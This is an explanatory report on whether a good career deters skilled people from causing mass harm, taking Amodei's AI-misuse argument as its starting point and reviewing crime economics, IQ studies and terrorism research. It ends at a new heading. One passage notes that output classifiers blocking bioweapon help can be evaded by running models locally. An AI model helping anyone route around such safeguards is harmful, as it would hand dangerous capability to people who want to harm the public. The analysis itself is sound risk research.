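# Opportunity cost of skilled labor as a safeguard against misuse

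## What is the claim that good careers protect against misuse?

In writing on AI safety, misuse means the deliberate use of a technology to harm people. Some of the worst kinds, such as releasing a disease, have so far required skills that few people have, and those few tend to have good jobs. A virologist who released a pathogen would risk her salary, her reputation and her freedom. Economists call what a person gives up by choosing one option over another the *opportunity cost* of that choice. Serious crime has a high opportunity cost for skilled people, and the claim is that this has helped to protect everyone else. If so, a technology that gave these skills to people without such careers would remove an unplanned protection.

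The claim in its current form comes from Dario Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, and he published the essay on his personal blog on 26 January 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

### Amodei's argument and where it came from

Amodei starts from the premise that large-scale destruction requires both motive and ability. A disturbed loner can carry out a school shooting but probably cannot build a nuclear weapon or release a plague. As long as only a small, highly trained group has the ability, the risk from any single person stays fairly low.

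He then suggests that the two "may even be negatively correlated", meaning that the people most able to do the harm are the least likely to want to. He gives no data for this, but describes someone able to release a plague as probably having a PhD in molecular biology, unusual resourcefulness, a promising career, a stable and disciplined personality, and "a lot to lose". He argues that such a person would kill great numbers of people for no gain only out of pure malice, intense grievance or instability.

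Amodei grants that there are exceptions and names three. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly twenty years. Bruce Ivins, a biodefense researcher, seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. The cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve gas, in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed 14 people. None of them used a contagious agent, and Amodei's explanation is that even they could not make or obtain one. If so, all three had the motive but lacked the know-how, which is evidence that skill is a barrier but not that careers hold people back. Ivins's case is even somewhat at odds with the claim about careers, since he had one in the relevant field.

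Amodei worries that a capable AI model could walk a person of average knowledge through a long and error-prone process over weeks or months, much as tech support helps a customer fix a computer. The loner would then have the virologist's ability but keep his own motives. This is what Amodei means by breaking the correlation. Ability would spread until no one could infer anything about a person's character or prospects from it. He finds biology the most frightening case, but applies the same reasoning to cyberattacks and to chemical and nuclear weapons. He adds that AI might also let existing experts do greater damage.

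Amodei took the title of this part of his essay, "A surprising and terrible empowerment", from Bill Joy's Wired article *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, compared twentieth-century weapons with the technologies he expected in the twenty-first. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological programs tended to require large-scale activity. He expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to require neither, so knowledge alone would be enough. Their products could also copy themselves, unlike a bomb, which goes off once. Joy called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and feared that it would empower "extreme individuals". He proposed giving up some lines of research altogether, which Amodei rejects as too pessimistic.

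Amodei added the negative correlation; careers play no part in Joy's argument. If anything, Joy's examples count against it. He recalls Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist loses his family to a senseless killing and builds a plague in revenge, and he remarks, "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist." On that view, skilled people can acquire terrible motives like anyone else, and the public has been lucky in which skills those who did happened to have.

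In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Holden Karnofsky (2024) made a version of the claim that doesn't rely on careers. He wrote that only a small share of the population could develop a given chemical or biological weapon and that the overlap with people who would want to is "even smaller". That is bound to be true because people with both traits are a subset of those with one, and it would be true even if experts were more likely than average to want to kill people. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president, so his views and Amodei's are not wholly independent.

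### The terms, with a locksmith

A locksmith who can open most front doors without leaving a mark has a high *ability* to burgle houses, where ability is the chance that a person who tries a given harmful act would succeed. The *skill barrier* is the training and practical competence the act requires. Part of her skill is *tacit knowledge*, the feel for a lock that comes with practice and that a manual conveys badly. Her *motive*, if she has one, is the wish to do the harm, whether for money, belief or a grudge. For her, the opportunity cost of a burglary is her shop, her customers' trust and her liberty. If locksmiths are less likely than other people to want to burgle houses, the *motive–ability correlation* is negative.

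A *novice*, someone with no training in the trade, might have a gadget that guides him through opening the lock. The gadget's *uplift* is how much it raises his chance of success compared with the other help he could have had, such as a library book or a patient friend. This report uses the word only for uplift from AI.

A safeguard based on careers can matter only for harms that are hard to cause without skill, which is why the argument focuses on pandemics and sophisticated cyberattacks and leaves shootings aside. Locksmiths' good character does little to protect householders from burglary, for example, because most burglars go in through a window, which takes no skill.

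Criminologists had the idea that a career can restrain people from crime long before anyone applied it to AI. The phrase "stake in conformity" comes from Jackson Toby's *Social Disorganization and Stake in Conformity* (1957). Open Oregon's textbook chapter *Control Theories* explains it as how much a person has to lose by offending, and gives the example of a married teacher with children who considers selling drugs.

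### What the claim runs together

Amodei's virologist is harmless for several reasons at once, and AI would affect them differently.

The skill barrier works against everyone, whatever their career prospects. It would protect the public even if virologists were no kinder than anyone else, because there are so few of them. Karnofsky cites an estimate from congressional testimony that about 30,000 people could assemble any influenza virus whose genome is public, though he notes that others might put the number lower. AI could weaken this protection. Karnofsky argues that an expert might be able to guide a relative novice remotely by exchanging pictures and video, and that a good enough model could take the expert's place. A commentary from the University of Virginia, *Dario Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology"* (2026), similarly argues that expertise, tacit knowledge and "operational friction"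 held back biological misuse, and that a model could help with the messy parts as well as the facts. AI does not supply materials or equipment, though, and Karnofsky allows that strict enough controls on precursors and made-to-order DNA could stop even a well-advised attacker.

AI help for novices does not reduce what a virologist would lose by misusing her skills, so opportunity cost should still deter her. But someone else could now get the ability to do harm without ever having had the career. His opportunity cost would be lower than hers but not zero, since he could still lose his freedom, and perhaps a family and a job he likes. AI may also change people's motives. *Beyond Misuse*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that AI's disruption of labor markets and institutions could itself create conditions for political violence.

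Long training also filters people, because someone who cannot bear years of failed experiments, or who alarms his supervisors, is likely to drop out before he becomes dangerous. The experts who remain tend to be patient and stable, regardless of their salary. AI could let a novice skip most of this filter, though perhaps not all of it. Amodei suggests that a process lasting months might take more patience than most disturbed people have, but he thinks this is flimsy protection to rely on. Cyberattacks carried out with AI require less patience. In his July 2026 essay *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier observes that AI systems can increasingly carry out such attacks with minimal prompting.

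Schneier also has a different explanation of why "murderous doctors and terrorist engineers are so rare". He thinks years of training instill a moral code. This explanation relies on education changing people, not on selection or the prospect of a good salary. People who get the ability without the skill are often outside any profession and its norms. He compares them to the "script kiddies" of earlier decades, who attacked computers with tools they had not written and did not understand.

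Colleagues and employers can also guard against misuse, because they can notice odd orders, ask questions and refuse to help. Travis Hirschi's 1969 theory of crime, as summarized in EBSCO's *Social bond theory*, likewise separates their influence from the pull of a career, with attachment to other people as one bond and commitment to education or a career as another. Kevin Kelly rests his whole case on the other people involved in *Myth of the Lone Villain*, a 2012 essay on the blog The Technium that he later updated for AI. He argues that powerful technology takes many people to run, and that the more people a project needs, the more resistance it meets from those who do not want to kill. He could find no example of one person, acting alone, who had killed more than hundreds, whereas the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people.

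An AI system could replace many of those helpers. Kelly accepts this but expects society to use the same systems to catch the villain. The companies that run the models would take over some of the supervision. Amodei says Anthropic uses a second program to detect and block output related to biological weapons. Schneier doubts that this will help for long, because people can run other models on their own computers, where no company monitors them.

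It matters which of these protections has prevented misuse, because they would fail in different circumstances. Suppose a virologist loses her post and her reputation. If fear of losing her career was holding her back, she is now more dangerous. If she was safe because the profession selects patient and stable people, little has changed. If supervision was the safeguard, the expert to worry about is the one who works alone, whether or not she is well paid. If Schneier is right about moral training, a self-taught expert poses more risk than a sacked professor.

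### Why an almost empty cell proves little

The shortage of murderous virologists does not prove that ability and motive are negatively correlated, as a made-up example shows. Imagine a country of 100 million adults in which 10,000 have the ability to cause some terrible harm and 10,000 have the motive. For simplicity, suppose that a person either has or lacks each one, and that the two are unrelated.

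| | Has the ability | Lacks the ability |
|---|---|---|
| **Has the motive** | 1 | 9,999 |
| **Lacks the motive** | 9,999 | 99,980,001 |

If one adult in 10,000 has the skill to do serious harm, one in 10,000 has the intent, and the two traits are independent, then one in 100 million should have both. A country of 100 million adults would have one dangerous person on average, even if good careers deterred nobody.

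In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. He assumes that a randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting mass destruction, out of hatred, revenge, delusion or even curiosity. Whether disaster happens then depends on how much this group overlaps with the "empowered actors" who have the means to cause it. His argument does not require skilled people to be any better than others.

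If the correlation is negative, and able people are only a tenth as likely as others to have the motive, the expected number of people with both ability and motive falls from 1 to about 0.1. A country would then have no such people about 90 percent of the time, compared with about 37 percent if the traits were unrelated. Finding nobody therefore favors the negative correlation by roughly two and a half to one, which is weak evidence to get from a whole country. Finding exactly one such person would favor unrelated traits by about four to one.

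The real record is about as thin. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, told the magazine Asterisk in *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic* that he knew of one historical figure who would definitely release a pandemic virus today if he had the knowledge. The record also mostly leaves out people who had the motive but never tried, or who failed early. This can produce a *selection effect*, a misleading pattern that arises because only some cases come to light.

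In the same example, if AI gave every adult in the country the ability, the number of people with both the ability and the motive would rise to 10,000, whether it had been one or a tenth of one before. The correlation determines how much protection there was to lose, but the harm that could follow depends on how many people have the motive and whether they would act on it.

### What would have to be true

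For good careers to have protected the public, and for AI to undo that protection, the evidence would have to give the right answers to these questions:

- Do people with more skill commit serious harm at a lower *rate* than others? A small number of skilled offenders is not enough, since there are few skilled people to begin with. Amodei himself acknowledges that many terrorists are relatively well educated, though he thinks his claim survives it.
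- Is the career the reason? If so, skilled people without good jobs should offend more than equally skilled people who have them.
- Does the prospect of losing a career restrain people who act from belief or grievance, or only those who are after money? Someone prepared to die has already written off the salary.
- Are there many people who want to cause mass harm and whom only a lack of skill is stopping? Amodei regards doubt on this point as the best objection to his view.
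- Does AI give such people enough of the missing ability to matter, including the part that comes from practice?

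## Do people with more skill commit less crime?

People with more schooling and better prospects commit less theft and assault, partly because they have more to lose. This pattern doesn't seem to hold for fraud, and it might not hold for other crimes that use the offender's professional skills, such as a virologist releasing a pathogen. Economists have a simple model of why these crimes should differ from theft and assault.

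### The choice to offend

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, analyzed crime as an economic choice. A person commits a crime if he expects to gain more from it than from putting the same time and resources into something else. On this view, criminals differ from other people in their costs and benefits, but not necessarily in their motives. Amodei, by contrast, assumes that only a few people have murderous motives.

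Ehrlich (1975), in *On the Relation between Education and Crime*, wrote out the rule in full and asked how schooling affects it. In slightly simpler letters than his, a person chooses crime when

(1 − p) U(W + C) + p U(W + C − F) > (1 − u) U(W + L) + u U(W + L − D)

where

- C is the gain from the crime, including any satisfaction it brings, expressed in money;
- L is what lawful work would pay;
- W is income from other sources, which the person has either way;
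- p is the chance, as he sees it, that he will end up convicted and punished;
- F is what the punishment would cost him, again in money;
- u is the chance of unemployment in lawful work, and D is what he would lose by it;
- U is utility, meaning how much he values a given amount of money, which allows for people who like or dislike risk.

The left side averages over getting away with the crime and paying for it. The right side averages over keeping a job and losing it. For someone with a secure job who neither likes nor dislikes risk, the rule reduces to

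C − pF > L

In words, he offends if the gain from crime, less the expected punishment, is more than lawful work would pay.

Opportunity cost appears in both L and F. L is the pay he gives up while offending. F includes the pay he would miss in prison and the lower earnings that come with a criminal record, along with fines and the misery of being locked up. F is likely to be larger for someone like the virologist. Becker observed that a prison sentence of a given length generally costs more to someone who could earn more outside, and Ehrlich added that a record may do particular damage to people with specialized training, whose high pay depends on a single occupation.

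Ehrlich saw no reason why education must reduce crime. If schooling raised legal pay, criminal takings and the losses from punishment in the same proportion, it might not change the choice between legal work and crime. If it helped only with legal work, it would make crime less attractive. Educated offenders might also be less likely to be caught, because they may be better at hiding their crimes.

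The risk of losing a career may deter professionals from crime less than the money at stake would suggest. Becker cited studies of seven serious crimes across American states in which offending usually responded more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the punishment. A ruined career is a severe punishment, but an unlikely one if the police rarely solve the crime. Professionals may not respond as those offenders did, however. Becker took the pattern to mean that offenders like risk, and people who spend ten years qualifying for a safe job may not.

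### Three people and two crimes

This invented example compares three people: a warehouse worker, an accountant with a good job, and an accountant who lost her job and now does casual work at the warehouse worker's wage. Each could spend the next year either burgling houses or running a fraud with false invoices. Burglary would bring in $70,000 for any of them. Fraud would bring in $150,000 for either accountant but only $10,000 for the warehouse worker, because he would botch most of it.

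Suppose both crimes carry a one-in-five chance of getting caught and a two-year sentence. All three people value two years of freedom at $100,000 and would also lose two years' pay. The employed accountant would lose another $300,000 over her lifetime because no firm would take her back. The other accountant has given up hope of practicing again. The table is in thousands of dollars.

| | Lawful pay (L) | Loss if caught (F) | Burglary, less expected punishment | Fraud, less expected punishment |
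|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Warehouse worker** | 30 | 160 | 38 | −22 |
| **Accountant with a good job** | 90 | 580 | −46 | 34 |
| **Accountant without one** | 30 | 160 | 38 | 118 |

The warehouse worker does slightly better from burglary than from his job, and he lacks the skill to commit fraud. The employed accountant does best by staying honest. The jobless accountant has the most to gain from crime of the three, because she has the skill to commit fraud and little to lose. Her training makes her more dangerous than the warehouse worker unless she has a good job.

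Even the employed accountant is honest only under certain conditions. The table assumes that the fraud would take her whole year. If she could commit it in the evenings and keep her salary, she would no longer give up $90,000, and an expected gain of $34,000 would be enough to tempt her. Her career would then deter her only if she put the chance of getting caught above about one in four. If the chance fell to one in twenty, she would do better to leave her job and commit fraud full time.

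Combining crime with legal work is normal. Ehrlich expected many offenders to do so, partly as insurance. Lochner (2004) reports in *Education, Work, and Crime* that more than 90 percent of the young American men in one survey who made money from crime also earned money from work that year. Of the people in state prisons in 1986, 69 percent had a job at the time of their arrest. Similarly, a scientist who misused the laboratory where she worked would keep her salary unless she was caught, so how much her career deterred her would depend on how likely she thought that was.

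### When skill pays in crime too

Lochner's contribution was to treat skill as something people build up over a lifetime, through schooling and training, at the cost of some earnings now. In the simplest version of his model, more skill means less crime when

g < w + r

Here g is how much an extra unit of skill adds to the return from an hour of crime, w is how much it adds to the pay for an hour of lawful work, and r is how much it adds to the expected loss from prison.

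Lochner assumes that skill does not raise the returns to theft, assault or drug dealing. Education raises wages but does not make anyone much better at stealing cars, so it should reduce car theft. Skill does raise the returns to forgery, fraud and embezzlement, and this gain could exceed the wages a skilled person loses by spending time on crime and in prison. He therefore predicts that education will reduce white-collar crime less than street crime, and may even increase white-collar crime. Programming skill can also raise the returns to crime, because both legitimate employers and criminals will pay for it.

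In the model, people's current pay can understate what they have to lose by committing crime. At seventeen, American boys with high and low scores on an aptitude test earn similar wages, yet those in the bottom quarter commit nearly three times as much crime as those in the top quarter. Lochner's explanation is that high scorers spend much of their time learning, so their pay understates their skills and prospects. He estimates that they have about 50 percent more skill than low scorers. For the same reason, a doctoral student on a small stipend may have as much to lose as a well-paid professional.

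Lochner tested the street-crime half of the prediction on the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which has followed 12,686 Americans since 1979. In 1980, when most of them were between 15 and 22, interviewers asked them about crimes they had committed. Among men aged 20 to 23, some income from crime was reported by nearly 30 percent of those with less than ten years of schooling, 33 percent of those with ten or eleven years, 24 percent of those whose schooling ended with high school, and 17 percent of those who had gone on to college.

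After he controlled for test scores, family background and local conditions, high school graduates were still nine percentage points less likely than dropouts to have made money from crime, and about ten points less likely to have committed a violent or property crime. Over the following five years, they were also 2.8 points less likely to be in jail when interviewed, a difference of 81 percent.

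None of this shows that having a career keeps people from committing crime. The gap in crime between future graduates and future dropouts was already wide at age fifteen, before any of them had a career. Lochner's model also allows for crime affecting schooling, since a boy with good opportunities in crime has little reason to stay in school.

Laws that raised the school-leaving age provide a better test, because they kept some teenagers in school who would otherwise have left. Lochner's later survey, *Education and crime* (2020), reviews this research. He and Enrico Moretti found that raising an American state's average schooling by a year lowered men's arrest rates by 11 percent or more. In Sweden, an extra year made men 7 percent less likely to have a criminal conviction and 16 percent less likely to go to prison. The American effect is close to what we would expect from the higher wages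 that schooling brings, and Lochner infers that much of the effect on men may come through pay and opportunity cost. This is good evidence that people commit less crime when they have more to lose.

This evidence is about teenagers on the point of dropping out of high school, while the claim about misuse concerns people with doctorates. In the American prison data, finishing high school made the most difference, and further schooling made little difference. A study of Italian regions found no sign that completing university reduces crime. Carr, Marie and Vujic, in a review also called *Education and crime*, caution that conclusions differ with the type of education and the group of people. An ordinary job may provide most of the restraint, and a distinguished career may add little. But few graduates go to prison anyway, so more education could not reduce the number by much.

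Research on women suggests that people who commit crimes risk losing more than pay. Lochner and Javier Cano-Urbina found that a one-year increase in average schooling cut American women's arrests for violent and property crime by more than half. The extra schooling had little effect on how much women worked, but it did improve their chances of marrying. Even among women of the same marital status, the more educated were less likely to be in prison.

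### Fraud, forgery and embezzlement

The youth survey has no data on white-collar crime, so Lochner tested that half of the prediction with FBI figures on men's arrests for forgery and counterfeiting, fraud, and embezzlement in 1960, 1970 and 1980. He compared these with the average schooling of men of each age in each state. An extra year of schooling was associated with 11 percent more arrests. The standard error was 7.3 percentage points, so the true effect could be anywhere from a slight fall to a rise of about a quarter. This estimate is too imprecise to show that education increases white-collar crime, but it makes a fall of 10 percent or more unlikely. He and Moretti had found a fall of roughly that size for violent and property crime.

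Age follows a similar pattern. Arrests for property and violent crime peak between 16 and 18 and then drop quickly, while arrests for white-collar crime peak later and decline more slowly. Lochner argues that theories based on maturity or settling down cannot easily explain this difference, but that his can, because older workers have more skill and skill helps with fraud. A simpler explanation is that few seventeen-year-olds have access to an employer's accounts. More schooling also leads more people into office jobs where they can embezzle, so the arrest figures cannot separate the effect of skill from the effect of access.

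Arrest records also leave out anyone the police never caught. Steffen Andersen, in *Do financial misconduct experiences spur white collar crime*, cites research suggesting that most fraud goes undetected. If educated fraudsters are better at hiding it, as Ehrlich thought they might be, education could increase fraud by more than the records show.

*Returns to education in criminal organizations* (Campaniello, Gray and Mastrobuoni, 2016) examines more directly whether education pays in crime, using the earnings of Italian-American mafia members. An extra year of education raised a mobster's income by about 8 percent on average, according to the University of Essex's *Did going to College help Michael Corleone?* (2016). The gain was 16 percent for those in fraud, embezzlement, tax evasion and counterfeiting, more than for Americans of similar age living in similar places, so g seems to have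 been large, at least for this group.

Yet Scientific American reported that mobsters had about a year less schooling than their neighbors. The two findings are compatible because education made a man a more successful racketeer but also gave him other ways to earn a living, and more of the educated seem to have stayed out. This kind of evidence supports the claim about careers, because skill is useful in racketeering and skilled people were still somewhat underrepresented in it. One year is a modest difference, though, and the mafia recruited through family and neighborhood as much as by merit.

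### Thieves who learned a trade

Some criminal skills are learned from other criminals rather than at school. Edwin Sutherland based *The Professional Thief* (1937) on the life story of a man he called Chic Conwell, who had worked as a pickpocket, shoplifter and confidence man. In Conwell's world, a newcomer could become a professional thief only if established thieves chose him, taught him and accepted him as one of their own. Peter Letkemann interviewed Canadian burglars and bank robbers for *Crime as Work* (1973), and he also described a trade that men learned from more experienced offenders, often in prison.

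These men had extensive tacit knowledge and long apprenticeships behind them, so the skill barrier did not keep them from crime. Most of them lacked a lawful market for their skill. A safecracker could in principle repair safes, but there are few such jobs, and an employer would want to know where he had trained. A pickpocket has no honest work available that uses his skill. In Lochner's terms, g was high and w was close to zero.

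Hospitals, universities and drug companies will all pay for what a virologist knows. If careers deter people from misusing their skills, the effect should be strongest for skills like this, and weakest for people who learned a dangerous skill outside any profession or whose profession no longer has work for them.

Both books are about people who had already become thieves, so neither shows how often skilled people turn to crime. For every safecracker Letkemann interviewed, there may have been a hundred locksmiths who could have done the same and never did. Criminologists have better data on general intelligence, which isn't the same as skill but makes many skills easier to learn.

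### Intelligence and convictions

Known offenders have lower IQ scores than other people. Oleson and Chappell (2012), in *Self-Reported Violent Offending Among Subjects with Genius-Level IQ Scores*, put their average at about 8 points below the population's 100. The gap differs greatly between types of offender. *Evaluating and reformulating the developmental taxonomic theory of antisocial behaviour*, a review of research on antisocial children, cites early work in which delinquents whose problems began in childhood and persisted scored 17 points below other children, while those who offended only as teenagers scored one point below. Much of the usual link therefore comes from a small group with serious problems from an early age, so it is weak evidence of whether a very clever adult is safer than an average one.

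Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by ...?*, matched the Swedish conscription tests of 700,514 men to their criminal records up to 2009. The tests covered the whole range of ability and sorted men into nine bands, with an average of 5. In a sample of brothers, men convicted of violence averaged 3.8, while those without such a conviction averaged 5.2. The conviction rate fell with each higher band.

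Family background accounts for part of the link, which was only about half as strong when full brothers were compared. Measurement error could explain some of that drop, but probably not all of it. Örebro University's *Why some avoid crime despite troubled childhoods* reports on a study of nearly 500,000 Swedish men and concludes that clear thinking can protect against crime even among those whose parents had criminal records.

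Clever offenders may be better at avoiding conviction. *Psychopathy Scores Predict Recidivism in High-risk Youth* (2024) raises the possibility that young people with higher IQs are rearrested less only because they are better at avoiding the police, not because they commit fewer crimes. Evasion probably isn't the whole explanation for ordinary violence. The model that Frisell and colleagues fitted to full brothers implies that roughly one man in five in the lowest intelligence band had a violent conviction, compared with about one in a hundred in the highest. If the two groups were equally violent, the cleverest men would have to be about twenty times better at escaping conviction over several decades. That is hard to believe for bar fights and threats, but easier to believe for poisoning or fraud, where the victim may never learn that there was a crime.

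The highest Swedish band covers about the top 4 percent of men, so it cannot show what happens among the exceptionally able.

### Oleson's survey of very clever people

For *Criminal Genius*, James Oleson asked 465 people with a mean IQ of 148.7 whether they had ever committed any of 72 offenses, ranging from abuse of work privileges to homicide. He asked 756 controls with a mean IQ of 115.4 the same questions. To his surprise, the high-IQ group reported more offenses per person, and for 50 of the 72 offenses, a larger share of that group than of the controls admitted to committing the offense.

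The sample can't support strong conclusions. Most of the high-IQ group belonged to a society for people with exceptional scores, according to Quartz, and the rest were students at elite universities and a few prisoners. People who join such a society may differ from equally clever people who don't. The controls were distance-learning students and included no prisoners. Oleson dates the high-IQ group to 1997 and the controls to 2004. Where he had no test result, he estimated a person's IQ from other information, such as education or occupation.

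The choice of offenses also matters, because his white-collar category includes copying copyrighted material and misreporting on tax forms alongside insider trading and computer hacking. A group could easily score higher on 50 of the 72 items without being more dangerous, and for many items the numbers were too small for the difference to mean much.

The controls were also well above average in intelligence, so comparing people at an IQ of 149 with people at 115 does not directly show how either group differs from the general population. Marvelli (2017) makes this criticism in a review of *Criminal Genius* but still thinks the results challenge the idea of a straight-line relationship between IQ and offending. Oleson suggests that offending may be higher at both ends of the IQ scale. That remains possible, though the Swedish convictions do not rise in the top band.

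Marvelli reports that Oleson's high-IQ offenders were arrested, prosecuted and sentenced at lower rates than offenders with lower scores. For eight violent offenses that Oleson and Chappell analyzed separately, the high-IQ group had more arrests than the controls but fewer convictions. The survey does not show whether these people were better at hiding evidence, had better lawyers or made a better impression in court. Any of the three would lower p in Becker's model. Clever people usually have more to lose if caught, but that deters them less if they rightly expect to get away with it.

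Oleson's interviews also suggest that very able people are not always well settled in society. Some of the highest scorers said they felt isolated because they found it hard to form close relationships with people less clever than themselves. He drew on Hirschi's theory of social bonds to explain their offending. In that theory, attachments to other people do as much as a good career to keep someone law-abiding, and a person can have the career without the attachments.

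### When the motive isn't money

Everything so far applies best to offenders who want money. Both Becker and Ehrlich allowed for other motives by counting psychological rewards as income, so C can include the pleasure of revenge. The mathematics still works, but the model loses most of its predictive power, because we can observe what revenge is worth to someone only by seeing what he gives up for it. Ehrlich acknowledged that on his assumptions crime always "pays" if one counts all the satisfaction the offender gets from it.

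The evidence linking pay to crime is also weaker for violence. *Skill-biased Technological Change, Earnings of Unskilled Workers, and Crime* (Mocan and Unel, 2011) used changes in technology to isolate shifts in the wages of unskilled American workers between 1983 and 2005. A 10 percent fall in weekly earnings raised property crime by about 10 percent but had no effect on violent crime.

Education seems to reduce violence. In Lochner and Moretti's estimates by type of crime, a one-year increase in average schooling was associated with almost 30 percent fewer arrests for murder and assault, but only about 6 percent fewer for burglary and larceny. If higher pay explained the drop, one would expect burglary and larceny to fall more. The estimates for individual crimes are erratic, with robbery arrests barely changing and rape arrests rising, so the exact sizes deserve little trust. Still, schooling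 probably affects violence through something besides wages. Lochner suggests that it may make people more patient, more averse to risk, or more likely to spend time with others who don't offend. That is closer to Schneier's view that training shapes character than to Amodei's emphasis on having a lot to lose.

Money has even less to do with mass killing. Almost every virologist would regard releasing a plague as a horror, which in the model makes C an enormous negative number. She would refuse even if she were unemployed or certain of getting away with it, so her salary doesn't make the public any safer. A salary also wouldn't deter someone like the biologist in Herbert's novel, whose family is dead and who wants revenge more than anything a career could give him.

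A career can deter only people between these extremes, who want to do the harm but want to keep their present lives more. Such people certainly exist for theft and fraud, and some may exist for murder. No one has measured how many scientists are like this, and we cannot infer the number from the studies of pay and crime. Ehrlich wrote in a footnote that "little can be said about the interaction between education and malevolence".

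## Why are so many terrorists well educated?

Terrorists mostly act from belief or grievance, so they are a better test than burglars of whether education and good prospects restrain people with those motives. At first sight, neither does. Gambetta and Hertog (2009), in *Why are there so many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?*, listed 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world and traced the schooling of 284. Of these, 69 percent had entered higher education, whether or not they finished. The higher education enrollment rate in the Arab world in the 1980s was about 12 percent. Even if none of the other 120 militants had gone beyond secondary school, the share would be 48.5 percent.

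Terrorists are often, but not always, well educated. Left-wing militants in postwar Europe, Japan and Latin America generally were. But the IRA, the Basque group ETA and Sri Lanka's Tamil Tigers drew mostly on working-class people with little schooling, and right-wing extremists in Germany and the United States also tend to have little. Still, *Stopping Suicide Attacks* (McBride and Richardson, 2010) treats it as established that insurgent groups typically recruit people with above-average education, citing the economists Alan Krueger and Jitka Maleckova among others.

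Lists of terrorist group members leave out everyone who wanted to join and didn't get in, so the lists could include many graduates even if able people were less likely to want to do harm.

### Who volunteers and who gets in

The political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita (2005), in *The Quality of Terror*, offers a model in which good prospects do hold people back and most attackers are educated anyway. It has a government, a terrorist organization and a population of possible volunteers. Each person compares joining with working. Put very simply, he volunteers if

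B > L

where L is what lawful work would pay, as in Ehrlich's rule, and B is what taking part is worth to him, including the satisfaction of serving the cause. If two people believe in the cause equally strongly, the one who could earn less is more likely to volunteer, and that will usually be the less educated one.

The organization then tests its volunteers and takes the most capable, so the attackers can be better educated than the population even though the volunteers as a group are less educated.

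A hypothetical example shows how large the difference can be. A population has 100,000 adults, a fifth of them educated, and a group needs 50 attackers.

| | Population | Volunteers | Chosen by the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Educated** | 20,000 | 100 | 50 |
| **Less educated** | 80,000 | 900 | 0 |
| **Share educated** | 20% | 10% | 100% |

One in 200 educated people volunteers, compared with about one in 90 of the others. Education more than halves the chance of volunteering, yet anyone who studied only the 50 attackers would conclude that it causes terrorism. This selection effect comes from how the group chooses its recruits.

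Now suppose the group has 150 places. It takes all 100 educated volunteers and fills the other 50 places from the rest. If a recession puts educated people out of work and 200 of them volunteer, the group can fill every place with an educated volunteer. There are still 150 attackers, because the group decides how many it wants, but they are better educated. A researcher can look for that change without data on the people the group turned away.

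Government crackdowns make attacks less likely to succeed, which lowers B. But they also anger people, which raises B, and damage the economy, which lowers L. A crackdown can therefore reduce or increase the number of volunteers, depending on which effects are stronger.

The selection effect occurs only when there are more volunteers than places and recruiters can judge ability. Real recruiters also care about loyalty. In McBride and Richardson's model, a recruiter wants someone with the skill to complete the mission and enough attachment to the group to go through with it, and finding out who has both takes time. He might well prefer a devoted laborer to a graduate whose loyalty is uncertain, so selection by education is probably weaker than in the table.

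### Palestinian attackers and unemployment

*Economic Conditions and the Quality of Suicide Terrorism* (Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor, 2012) tests the model on the Second Intifada, a Palestinian uprising. It uses Israeli Security Agency reports that give the age, schooling, home town and faction of 157 people who carried out or attempted suicide attacks between September 2000 and December 2006. Of these, 39 failed, some because they lost their nerve and others because security forces stopped them. The list is unusually complete, since most data on terrorists cover only those whom the authorities caught or identified.

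Thirty-one of the 157 attackers, about 20 percent, had some higher education, compared with 8 percent of Palestinians overall. The gap might be smaller in a comparison with Palestinians of the same age, because the attackers were 21 on average and Palestinian schooling was rising. The model's main condition seems to have held, because a 2001 field study reported that Hamas had so many candidates for suicide missions that choosing among them was one of its biggest problems.

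The researchers matched each attacker to economic conditions in his or her home district in the quarter before the attack, using labor surveys with more than 620,000 responses. They allowed for the district's population, the number of Palestinians Israeli forces had killed there, and differences between years. They counted everyone without work as unemployed, including people who weren't looking for it. When unemployment was one percentage point higher, the next quarter's attacker was 1.37 points more likely to have some higher education, 0.62 points more likely to be over 20, and 0.81 points more likely to have a history of involvement in terrorism. Unemployment typically varied by about five points, enough to make an educated attacker about a third more likely.

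The number of attacks, by contrast, did not follow unemployment. The two seemed to rise and fall together at first, but the link disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between years. The model predicts this if organizations decide how often to attack and the economy affects only who is available. Jobs could still affect recruitment. *Terrorist Factions* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2008) argues that changes that reduce recruitment often make a movement more extreme, and the two effects could cancel out in a count of attacks.

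These results suggest that good prospects can restrain people who act from belief, even people prepared to die. A suicide attacker gives up the rest of his life, and he gives up more if that life includes a good job. But Benmelech and colleagues mention a simpler possibility, that unemployed people spend more time in places such as mosques, where recruiters can find them. If so, a job protects people by keeping them busy, and what they stand to lose matters less.

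The evidence is also fragile because there were only 31 educated attackers, so the estimate depends heavily on the method of calculation. Without the adjustment for differences between years, it was 1.06 points, with a margin of error too wide to rule out zero. Adding data on Israeli curfews, which were available only from May 2002, cut the sample by more than half and lowered the estimate to 0.61. There were too few cases to compare each district with itself over time, so a lasting difference between districts, such as a nearby university, could explain part of the result. The margins of error are also based on very few regions, which tends to make findings look more certain than they are.

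Unemployment also had no consistent effect on how many people the attackers killed or wounded. Benmelech and Berrebi had found earlier that more educated and experienced attackers did more damage. Unemployment may therefore have made attacks deadlier indirectly, but the casualty figures don't confirm it.

Hamas, which ran schools and provided welfare and medical care, also accounted for a larger share of attackers when unemployment was higher. People who rely on a group's services when work is scarce may do more for it, regardless of what they could earn elsewhere.

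### Did the volunteers have worse prospects?

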